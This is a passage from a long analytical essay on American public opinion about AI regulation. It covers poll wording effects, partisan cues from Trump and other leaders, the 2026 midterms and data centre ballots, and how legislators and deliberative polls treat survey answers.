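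People want both, but choose safety when they have to choose. Swartz gives no percentages, so it isn't clear how much mentioning China reduced support. Change Research could have measured this by leaving China out of the question for a random half of its sample. The question also presented the rules as certain but falling behind China as only a possibility. Someone might accept a 10% risk of falling behind but not a 90% risk, and "potentially" could mean either.

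Mentioning China can work for or against AI rules. TechNet used it as a reason to limit state laws, and 67% were concerned that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder to beat China. The AI Policy Institute used foreign adversaries as a reason to control the technology, and 71% in its survey gave priority to keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage, while 17% gave priority to developers' freedom to innovate. Most people who were worried about China could have agreed with both organisations.

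Most people don't seem to see arming against China and cooperating with it as opposites. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard with China to avoid an arms race. The two answers correlated at −0.05, so knowing one barely helped predict the other. Among people who had first read about the risks of an arms race, the correlation was −0.12, still very weak.

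Opinion on international cooperation is less settled. The AI Policy Institute presented arguments for and against shared safety standards with other countries, including that adversaries like China would ignore them, and 55% were in favour, 26% opposed and 19% unsure. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a May poll in which voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Acting independently sounds more attractive than opposing safety standards, which probably explains much of the difference between the two polls. Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also had no clear preference between national and international regulation.

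### When a different wording is a different question

Two wordings of a question often describe different things, and someone with firm opinions should then answer them differently. Gaps like these are therefore not enough to show that people have no real opinions.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems (2025)* reports a randomised experiment in which people imagined working at a technology company in ten years' time and coming to believe that its largest AI model had conscious experiences. Among those told nothing more, 42% supported the project and 34% opposed it. Among those told there were no safeguards, 21% supported it and 60% opposed it. Among those told there were safeguards, 48% supported it and 30% opposed it. One sentence could halve support, but this is a sensible response because a project without safeguards is worse. People told nothing about safeguards answered much more like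 those told there were some, so most of them may have assumed there were some.

Support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63% preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful AI to having no regulation, and 17% preferred no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures, although the institute described the ban in almost the same words both times. At least 42% of the sample therefore preferred the ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to safety measures. The drop in support need not mean that people's views were inconsistent, because someone who likes safety measures best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in the first question and safety measures in the second.

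Questions about data centres produced a similar result. When the choice was between allowing data centres in their community with no AI-specific regulation and not allowing them at all, 57% of respondents would not allow them. When the first option was data centres with rules on AI, 38% would not allow them and 47% would. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a simpler question with "neither" as a middle option, and 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% chose "neither". Any of these results could support a headline about local opposition, but only comparing the first two questions shows that some of the opposition depends on the rules.

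Another way to test whether people are answering the question is to keep the wording the same and change the subject. Demand Progress asked whether people worried more that the government would regulate AI too much or not enough, then asked the same about business in general. For AI, 68% worried about too little regulation and 21% about too much. For business, 44% worried about too little and 45% about too much. Among Republicans, 62% worried about too little regulation of AI and 61% about too much regulation of business, so at least 23% must have given both answers. If people were just reacting to the word "regulate", their answers to the two questions would have been much more alike.

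The word "regulation" does seem to matter to some conservatives. In message tests in August 2026, Engagious (2026) found that they were more receptive to specific interventions than to "more regulation" as a concept, because they distrusted bureaucracy. This would help explain why Navigator's question about more regulation got less support than Quinnipiac's about safety standards. It also fits with people having real preferences about what a rule does and a separate dislike of the officials they associate with the word.

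### What stays the same

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, some of them with arguments on both sides. Support ranged from 59%, for government safety testing, to 78%, for mandatory safety measures over no regulation. Opposition never rose above 24%. The same people answered all eight questions, so some who had already chosen oversight may have done so again to be consistent, and the institute wrote every question. But the pause experiment, Brodeur and colleagues' texts and Change Research's trade-off support the same conclusion, and they come from researchers and pollsters with different interests. Most Americans who express a view want government to limit AI, and no wording has reversed that.

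The size of the majority is much less certain. Agreement with a short, one-sided statement can exceed 80%, but it is usually between 55% and 71% when the question includes the opposing argument. A campaigner and a company could therefore cite different figures for the same public.

Views on specific policies, such as preemption, bans and international agreements, change most with wording. Sometimes this is because people are ranking the options on offer, which is a reason to tell them the alternatives. With preemption, the gap between nearly identical questions suggests that many people have no view at all. A pollster could measure how many by randomly splitting 4,500 people into three equal groups, giving each group the wording used by the Institute for Family Studies, YouGov or TechNet, and offering everyone a "no opinion" option. With 1,500 people per wording, chance alone would usually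 produce a gap of less than four points between two versions.

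## Whether opinions on AI follow parties and leaders

People who have never considered whether Congress should block state AI laws may still have a firm opinion of Donald Trump, who wants Congress to do it. Once they learn his position, they can use it to form their own. An elite cue like this can quickly organise public opinion without anyone thinking harder about the issues.

### How leaders tie opinions together

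Converse thought the public learns which positions go together mostly from politically engaged people. Suppose half the public are Democrats and half are Republicans. In each party, 70% favour licensing AI developers and 70% favour limits on data centres, and the two answers are unrelated. Democratic leaders then endorse both policies, and Republican leaders oppose both. Support for each policy rises to 90% among Democrats and falls to 50% among Republicans.

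A poll still shows 70% support for each policy, but the gamma between the two answers has risen from 0 to about 0.41. That is closer to Converse's average for congressional candidates on domestic issues (0.53) than to his average for the public (0.23). The gamma rose because people learned where their side stands, not because they discovered a connection between licences and data centres.

Zaller argues that people who follow politics are the first to adopt leaders' views, because they hear those views first. Attentive people in both parties move the same way when leaders agree, but when leaders split, attentive Democrats and Republicans move apart before anyone else does.

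The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters mostly adopt the policy views of politicians they already support, rather than choosing politicians for their policies. A single survey can't distinguish the two, since a candidate's supporters will tend to agree with him either way. Lenz therefore used panel surveys from periods when an issue suddenly became prominent. In the American election of 2000, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Lenz found mostly that people who already supported Bush came to like the idea, not that people who already liked it moved towards Bush when they learned his position. He found the same pattern in other cases. Voters did judge politicians on their performance, such as how the economy did, but few switched sides over policy.

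Supporters also hear more of their candidate's arguments, so some of the voters Lenz saw following their candidate may have been persuaded by those arguments. Experiments can separate the effect of a leader's position from the effect of arguments. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) gave Americans arguments on 24 policy issues and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the other side. The leaders' positions changed people's opinions, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive to people who were told that their leader disagreed as to people who weren't.

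Arguments about AI also persuade people. Margalit and Raviv randomly assigned over 1,500 workers to a human or an AI "boss" and interviewed them in three waves. Working for the AI changed their performance but not their attitudes towards using AI in public decisions. Information about the technology did change their attitudes, even when it conflicted with their prior beliefs or recent experience. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey, found that people were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five regulatory proposals it asked about.

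### Where the parties' voters stand

In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share had fallen among Republicans from 59% in 2023, and had risen among Democrats from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

The Republican fall is consistent with Republicans following their leader, since Trump returned to office in January 2025 and promoted AI. But three quarters of the Democratic rise happened while Biden was president, so opposition to Trump can't explain most of it.

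Trust in regulators looks much more partisan. In a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Many people probably based their answers partly on who was president, but confirming this would require asking the same question under a Democratic president.

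A year later, most people in both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 held this view, including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% agreed.

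The same survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and the University of Pennsylvania political scientist Matt Levendusky called the relative lack of polarisation "particularly striking". The gap was about ten points narrower than the one on immigration, but nearly three times the one on whether government has done too little. Few people can have known what Harris would have done about AI, so most must have based their answers on their opinions of her and Trump.

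The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question. *Trump and AI* reports results from a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, with questions about both priorities and the president.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* (2026) |
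| Want more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 | Navigator Research |
| Trust the US to regulate AI | 36% | 54% | 18 | Anderson and Bishop |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | AP-NORC |
| Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 | *Trump and AI* |
| Harris would have done better | 73% | 8% | 65 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

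Republicans and Democrats differ least when asked what they want and most when the question names a politician. The gap is in between when they are asked what government has done, perhaps because loyal Republicans hear that as a question about Trump's record. The exception is the question about the speed of AI development, which shows a 22-point gap although it names no one. But Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown about two weeks before AP-NORC's interviews. Different pollsters ran these surveys on different dates, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

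### What Republicans have heard from Trump

Trump's argument against slowing down AI is about China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). His administration has also kept trying to stop states from regulating AI. After Congress refused to stop them, the White House ordered the Justice Department to act against states with their own AI laws, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), an essay by a Democratic congresswoman.

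Some Republicans seem to have adopted the argument that the US should stay ahead of China on AI. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to accept falling behind China to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to consider staying ahead important.

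Most Republicans haven't followed Trump much further than that. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, and none were unsure. Only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% were unsure. Asked whether Trump cares more about innovation or safety, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% didn't know. Since 73% put safety first themselves, at least 15% must have put safety first while believing that Trump put innovation first.

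Data centres are a harder test of whether Republicans follow Trump, because his AI policy depends on building more of them. The UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that Republicans opposed having one in their community by 52% to 18%. Even Trump's strongest supporters were against it, by 42% to 25%. Opposition to a local data centre is limited evidence that Republicans disagree with Trump's policy, because a person can want the country to build data centres but not want one nearby.

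Republican leaders haven't agreed on a message either, so Republicans who want AI regulated can find a party leader who agrees with them. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis opposed blocking state AI laws and pushed for an AI "bill of rights". The Trump administration fought Republicans in Utah over an AI safety bill. Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico in May that Republican voters "by and large are not buying this idea" that having no regulation is best.

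### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and commentators disagree about how much AI contributed. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to Democrats' use of voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

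The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest share of any option (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Trahan cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor. Both can be right, because an issue can be a major factor for many voters but decide the vote of very few.

The side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local contests where the question was directly on the ballot. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their community. These voters were deciding a real outcome near their homes, so their votes are harder to dismiss as nonattitudes than answers to a pollster. But the votes are weak evidence of opinion on licences or safety audits. Andrew Mamo, who advised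 Democratic campaigns, said that voters weren't angry about any specific thing AI was doing and felt that the world was "less and less in their control". A feeling that general could turn into support for, or opposition to, almost any policy.

The election probably changed what leaders will say more than what voters think. Until now, Democrats in Congress could oppose Trump's policy without agreeing on one of their own. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect that pressure to produce results will divide them, since very different kinds of Democrats won. The parties also cooperate to some extent. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, jointly introduced a bill on safety and transparency, and Trahan now wants to strengthen it so that the government could pause dangerous models.

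Neither party has much of a reputation on AI for voters to rely on. In mid-September, Rothschild's (2026) *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll on which party voters trusted more with the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead. AP-NORC's figures were 23% for the Democrats and 21% for the Republicans.

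### A politician with no party

In October and early November 2024, Battiston and colleagues ran the largest experiment on political messages about AI, with participants in the United States, Germany and Italy. Only 24% of participants knew that language models work by prediction, rather than by fixed rules or by copying the human brain, although a correct answer could earn them money. About 12% gave a close estimate of the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country. Even so, 64% of those who read no political message wanted politicians to intervene.

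The other participants read three paragraphs by a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic, or balanced about AI and automation. They had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing, so they received the message far more reliably than they would from a speech on television. The pessimistic text raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it slightly.

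The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the other two statements made jobs a bigger concern mainly among people who had been optimistic. This may be partly because people who are already worried about jobs have little room to become more worried. The effects did not differ significantly between people on the left and people on the right.

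Battiston and colleagues then offered three petitions on Change.org, one matching each statement. Among people who had read no statement, 45% said they would sign one, as did 43% of the whole sample. About 3% signed. The gap suggests that few people felt strongly, but it doesn't prove that the other 40% were insincere, because signing in public takes more effort than ticking a box and the link only came at the end of the survey. The researchers calculate that 3% would mean 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but that assumes every American would take the survey and receive the link.

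Willingness to sign a petition fell by 3 points after the optimistic statement and by 3.5 after the balanced one, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. Among people still willing to sign, the balanced petition's share rose by 3.9 points after the optimistic statement and by 6.1 after the balanced one. On this basis, Battiston and colleagues say that politicising AI reduced polarisation. But part of the result comes from people with optimistic or pessimistic views declining to sign, which doesn't necessarily mean that they agree with each other more than before.

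The effects on policy views had disappeared about two months later, when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no difference between the groups. Trump's election and the collapse of the German government happened in between, but a settled opinion should have survived both. The considerations view predicts this pattern, because people have the statement in mind when they first answer but no longer do two months later.

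None of this shows what will happen when real parties take sides. The fictitious politician in Battiston and colleagues' study belonged to no party, so a German Green and an American Republican had only the arguments to go on. The study tested whether people respond to reasons about AI, but not whether they would respond to a leader.

### Experiments that name a leader

Very few experiments have attached a party or a leader to an AI policy. Mitts and Raviv's *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (2024) comes closest. In a representative American survey, they randomly varied the content and source of messages about racial bias, automation and language models. Their summary describes the design but gives no results. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment that ran from August to November 2026, has no reported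 results yet. Its participants think about AI from the standpoint of different identities, such as their economic one, and then divide $100 between four organisations.

Without experiments, researchers have to infer the influence of party cues from correlations. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more in favour of moderating what AI systems produce, for example to make it safer or less biased, and attributed this to party signals because the parties' leaders express similar views. The same correlation would appear if people with certain values supported those parties and formed their views on moderation independently. Women were also more supportive than men, which can be explained without party cues.

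On other subjects, Trump's endorsements strongly influence opinion. According to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*, a randomised test for Politico found that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill he endorsed. Endorsements from other Republicans had much less effect, in some measures under half as much. Trump's endorsement had the reverse effect on people who opposed him. If he campaigned for an AI law, it might therefore lose support among Democrats as well as gain it among Republicans.

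### What legislators and local officials agreed on

Voters can only learn a party line on AI if the party has one. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. About 2% of those they contacted replied, so the sample probably overrepresents legislators interested in AI. About 65% wanted to start regulating AI now, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans saw its social and ethical risks as a major concern.

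Democrats and Republicans disagreed on how to regulate AI. Two thirds of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. The parties also disagreed about uses of AI that touched on older disputes. Half of Democrats, but only 18% of Republicans, thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits. They differed little on driverless cars, where 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

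Local officials also disagreed about policy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of regulating AI in general, and of specific policies such as bias audits for hiring software and taxes on companies' use of robots. The launch of ChatGPT between the two surveys doesn't appear to have changed what officials expected AI to do.

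Pew's figures show that much of the growth in Democrats' concern happened between 2021 and 2023. The public's worry about AI therefore grew while politicians disagreed about policy but had no clear party line on whether to worry. People may have taken cues from scientists, journalists or the heads of AI companies, but it's hard to see how their concern could have come from their party.

Jacobson and colleagues followed four cases to see what makes AI partisan and found that the content of the bill mattered more than the technology. In 2019, Idaho considered rules for software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The first version of the bill required proof that the software was free of bias, and legislators argued over whether racial bias was a real problem. The sponsor cut that requirement but kept public access to how the software worked, and the legislature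 passed the bill unanimously. Bail companies, which such software threatened to put out of business, had lobbied for the bill.

In Illinois, by contrast, agreement between the parties weakened. In 2019 both parties supported making employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. Colorado's 2021 law on AI in insurance passed on a party-line vote, with insurers and civil rights groups on opposite sides. The next year, some of the Republicans who had opposed it voted to restrict facial recognition, after six academics testified in favour.

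From these cases, Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers of partisan conflict: how a bill defines the problem, how strict its rules are, who lobbies for or against it, and which existing policy area it falls under. They call the early agreement on mild rules a possible "pseudo-consensus", because Democrats may have seen those rules as a first step and Republicans as a way to avoid stricter ones.

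### Consensus, or waiting for a cue

The public's agreement on AI could split along party lines, as it did on climate change. In 1997, Gallup found almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats on whether global warming had already begun. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 points. Over those years the two parties' leaders had moved apart on the issue, and so had the news their voters followed.

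The best evidence for a real consensus is that majorities of Republicans still want more AI regulation and put safety ahead of innovation, after more than a year of a Republican president arguing against AI rules. But many Republicans never received a clear cue from their leaders, so their views don't show that they resisted one. Three in ten couldn't say whether the president favours safety or innovation, and other Republican leaders take differing positions.

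The parties probably do agree on the aims of AI policy, but their apparent agreement on how to achieve them is probably not real. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. They split on minimising environmental harm and competing with other countries, which the parties were arguing about long before AI. Human control of AI, like transparency in Idaho, was not already a partisan dispute, so leaders would have to work harder to divide people over it. A specific law would be much easier to divide people over because it would have a sponsor, a cost and an enforcement agency.

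An experiment could now test whether opinions on AI follow leaders, using two policies on which Trump's position is public. One is slowing AI development, which most Americans support. The other is blocking state AI laws, on which many seem to have no view. Researchers would randomly split 6,000 people into four equal groups. One group would get the plain questions, one would learn Trump's position, one would read his argument about China without his name, and one would get both the position and the argument. With about 650 Republicans in each group, chance would usually produce a gap of less than six points between two groups. If Republicans moved towards Trump on state laws but hardly at all on slowing down, their concern about speed would look like a real attitude. If they moved a long way on both, the bipartisan majorities would be secure only while leaders stayed silent. The researchers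 would need to interview everyone again two months later, since the effects that Battiston and colleagues found had disappeared by then.

The 2028 presidential campaign offers a chance to run the other test, the one Lenz used. Pollsters would have to interview a panel before the candidates commit themselves on AI, then again after voters have learned the candidates' positions. A voter who wants mandatory safety tests but whose preferred candidate opposes them can change her mind about the tests or about the candidate. In the UMass Poll, the share of Americans who said Trump had handled AI poorly rose by seven points between March and September 2026, to 57%. Some of them may have judged him by what they wanted done about AI, but others may have just liked him less by September. Only a panel that had already recorded their opinions of both AI policy and Trump could distinguish the two groups.

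## What survey answers can contribute to AI policy in a democracy

Even if party leaders never divide the public over AI, a senator who reads that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards still has to decide what to do about it. She could treat the figure as an instruction to pass a law, a warning about what voters won't forgive, or a first reaction that people might revise after discussing the subject. She could also ignore it and use her own judgement. These four responses reflect different views of what polls are for, and some require much more of people's answers than others.

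### Polls as a mandate

George Gallup, the best known early American pollster, argued in 1940 that polls could show legislators what the public wanted between elections. Elections do this badly because each person has one vote to express their views on prices, abortion, immigration and everything else. Only 1% of voters in the 2026 midterms said AI drove their vote. If most Americans want safety tests for AI, polls may be the only way to find out.

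The University of Maryland group behind the CISSM survey asks people about proposals taken mostly from bills in Congress. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that 78% of 2,509 adults surveyed in February wanted AI programs that make critical decisions, such as who gets a loan, to pass a government test before use, and 80% wanted a new federal agency to oversee AI. Support for the test was 81% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to CISSM. The 2025 respondents had read arguments on both sides, and 59% to 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing.

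Claiming a mandate for a particular bill requires more of people's attitudes than any other use of polls. Their attitudes must be coherent enough that they prefer the bill to the realistic alternatives, and stable enough that they still prefer it when it takes effect. They also need some idea of what they would give up for it. Opinions on AI are weakest on this kind of question, as the preemption polls showed. Even the 80% support for a new agency is hard to act on, since voters in Navigator's poll trusted independent experts more than a new federal agency. These views don't contradict each other, but a senator choosing between an agency and a panel of experts gets no clear guidance from them.

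Sometimes the public has no preferred policy, however clear each person's views are. Suppose Congress can license AI developers, ban the most powerful systems or do nothing, and the public divides into three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | License | Ban | Do nothing |
| Group B | Ban | Do nothing | License |
| Group C | Do nothing | License | Ban |

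Two thirds of people prefer licensing to a ban, two thirds prefer a ban to doing nothing, and two thirds prefer doing nothing to licensing. Three pollsters could each ask about a different pair and report a large majority. Yet whichever policy Congress chose, two thirds of the public would prefer one of the others. The French philosopher Condorcet described cycles like this in the 18th century. This one occurs because group B ranks licensing, the middle option, last. Its members might think that licences would only make dangerous systems look respectable.

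### Polls as a limit on leaders

V. O. Key, a political scientist at Harvard, thought politicians should pay attention to opinions people don't yet express. In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), he called these latent opinion, the views voters would turn out to have if something roused them before the next election. He compared public opinion to a system of dikes, which keep government within bounds without setting its course. Kennedy was thinking this way when he expected voters to punish him if he lost South Vietnam.

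This view is compatible with most of the evidence for nonattitudes. People can change their answers from month to month and know nothing about any bill, as long as most lean the same way and care enough to react when a leader goes too far. Opinion on AI seems to meet the first condition in many countries. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. People in all six countries opposed letting companies develop AI without government restrictions, though many were ambivalent about how to regulate it. On data centres, American voters met the second condition, winning almost every local contest in which they could vote directly.

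Nobody can observe a limit like this until a leader crosses it, so politicians have to guess where it is, and their guesses depend on what they think of voters. *Are politicians democratic realists?* surveyed more than 2,000 elected local politicians in Canada and the United States and found that they held very different theories of why people vote as they do. A mayor who thinks voters forget quickly has little reason to fear a decision whose harm will appear in ten years. Politicians might also conclude from Battiston and colleagues that a backlash over AI is unlikely, since reading a politician's message about AI mostly did not make people more willing to sign a petition. But *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* argues that whether parties can exploit AI will depend on whom the public believes it helps and hurts, and those beliefs could change.

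Key's view also gives a leader no way to judge whether the public is right. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that public opinion will shape both where AI policy should go and where it will go. A limit on leaders concerns only where it will go. A senator who obeys that limit avoids losing her seat but may still make bad policy.

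### Leaving it to representatives and experts

Christopher Achen, who defended voters against Converse in 1975, later became one of the best-known sceptics about what voters can do. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), he and Larry Bartels attack what they call the folk theory of democracy, in which people choose leaders for their policies and so steer the government. They argue that most people vote according to group loyalties, and that they reward or punish incumbents for things no government controls. Their most famous example is that beach towns in New Jersey seem to have turned against President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 after a series of shark attacks. (Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined many more attacks and elections and found little sign that sharks affect votes.)

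If Achen and Bartels are right, polls are a poor guide to AI policy. Someone who has carried out safety audits knows better than most voters what an audit should involve. The economist Joseph Schumpeter went further in 1942, arguing that voters should choose their leaders and then leave them alone. Achen and Bartels don't propose rule by experts, and they worry that power is already too unequal.

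On this view, people don't need attitudes to AI policy. They only need to notice when leaders fail and vote them out. But that is hard with AI, because a harm may appear years after the decision that caused it, and Achen and Bartels doubt that voters blame the right people.

Representatives may also see AI differently from the people they represent. The Canadian survey for *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* found local politicians more optimistic than their constituents about technology's effects on workers. A gap remained after adjusting for the main differences in the two groups' composition.

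Politicians may be more optimistic because they understand the economics better, or because AI doesn't threaten their own jobs. Politicians who had seen disruption up close, in communities that earlier automation had affected heavily, were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits, which gives some support to the constituents' view. The comparison can't show who is right about AI, which may affect work differently from industrial robots. But a politician can learn from it that her assumptions about AI and jobs probably differ from her voters', which is useful even if she doesn't think polls should determine legislation.

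Local American officials became more supportive of regulating AI between 2022 and 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, and the increase remained after the researchers controlled for party, age and education. The nonattitude problem may therefore affect representatives as well as voters, at least on a subject this new.

### Whether Congress follows the public

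Leaving decisions to representatives is easier to defend if they listen to the public. To test whether they do, Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Software searched the tweets for keywords associated with three ways of framing the issue: innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries.

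In a week when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI than their usual 6.7, a rise of 22%. Congress's effect on the public was much smaller, about 2%. The public's apparent effect on Congress was 20% for tweets about innovation. The effects for ethics (13%) and competition (4%) could both be due to chance.

Schiff concludes that policymakers may listen to the public only when it talks about AI's economic side, which seems too strong a conclusion about ethics. All of Congress posted only about two tweets a week on the subject, so a real effect would be hard to detect, and 13% is not far from 20%. The public's tweets also probably don't represent the public as a whole, because people who use the hashtag #AI are probably enthusiasts or work in technology. About 19% of their tweets mentioned innovation, and 5% mentioned ethics.

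Meanwhile, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's tweets about AI to about half of them, but its share of the public's tweets rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Members must have picked up that concern somewhere other than #AI, possibly from newspapers, since ethics also became more prominent in the *New York Times*'s coverage of AI. Schiff warns that outside events could have moved both Congress and the public. Tweeting about a subject is also very different from voting on it. The study makes it plausible that public attention can put AI on the agenda, but it doesn't show that public opinion decides what Congress does next.

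### What discussion does to opinions

The fourth view treats a poll answer as the beginning of an opinion. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think if they had a good chance to consider a subject. Researchers interview a random sample, send its members balanced briefing materials and bring them together, usually for a weekend. The participants discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they answer the same questionnaire again.

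Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, argues that such discussion can reduce polarisation and deepen people's judgement. On this view, it doesn't matter much if people arrive with nonattitudes, because the event gives them information and time. They need the capacity to learn and some values with which to weigh what they hear. But after a weekend of discussion, the participants no longer resemble the public. A law that 70% of them support may still be unpopular with the millions who did not take part.

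List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion makes majority cycles less likely. (Fishkin is one of the authors, so this is not an independent check on his method.) A cycle can't occur if the options can be placed on a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With doing nothing at one end, a ban at the other and licensing in between, groups A and C fit this pattern and only group B breaks it. If $m$ is the largest number of people whose rankings fit any one line and $n$ is the number of people, then

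$$S=\frac{m}{n}$$

measures how ordered the public's preferences are. In the licensing example $S$ is two thirds, the lowest value possible with three options. With four options it can fall to one third.

List and colleagues calculated $S$ before and after nine deliberative polls on 13 issues and found that it rose by 0.101 on average. The gain was largest on seven issues that had received little public attention, mostly about how Texas electricity companies should meet demand, where $S$ rose by 0.141 from an average of 0.486. It didn't rise on three prominent issues, the Australian republic, the British monarchy and the airport in New Haven, presumably because people had already heard the arguments about them.

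After discussion, participants disagreed slightly more on average, though their first choices became more concentrated on 4 of the 13 issues. But they were more likely to be disagreeing about the same thing, such as how much to pay for cleaner electricity. Many also changed their minds, and on 8 issues a different option would now have beaten every other in a head-to-head vote. On those issues, a legislator who treated the first round of answers as a mandate would have chosen a different policy from one who used the answers given after discussion.

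Participants might simply have copied the preferences of politicians they liked. $S$ rose by 0.147 among the half who knew most by the end and by 0.052 among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed to the rise. But some of the better-informed half must have known a lot already, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what people learned over the weekend.

As a political issue, AI looks more like electricity in Texas than like the British monarchy, because most voters still don't make it a priority. If so, discussion ought to make opinions about it somewhat more orderly, though this effect may weaken as AI receives more attention.

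### Deliberative polls on AI

Meta, which owns Facebook, has paid for several deliberative polls on its own products. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one held online over a weekend in October 2023, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same questions twice without joining the discussions.

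Compared with the control group, participants' ratings changed significantly on 4 of 36 proposals in the United States, 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany and 11 in Spain. That is 30 of 144 comparisons, when chance would produce about 7. The discussions changed some opinions but left most about the same. Chang and colleagues point out that it is also useful to know which opinions survive a weekend of counterarguments. However, a study with groups of a few hundred people can miss small shifts, so some of the other opinions may have changed too.

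When participants changed their views, they mostly did so in a sensible direction. Relative to the control group, support for letting chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them fell by 0.6 points on a 0–10 scale in the United States and 1.1 in Brazil. Support for using past conversations when people know about it and can delete them rose by 0.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. Participants seem to have become more attentive to the conditions attached to a practice, which yes-or-no poll questions usually leave out.

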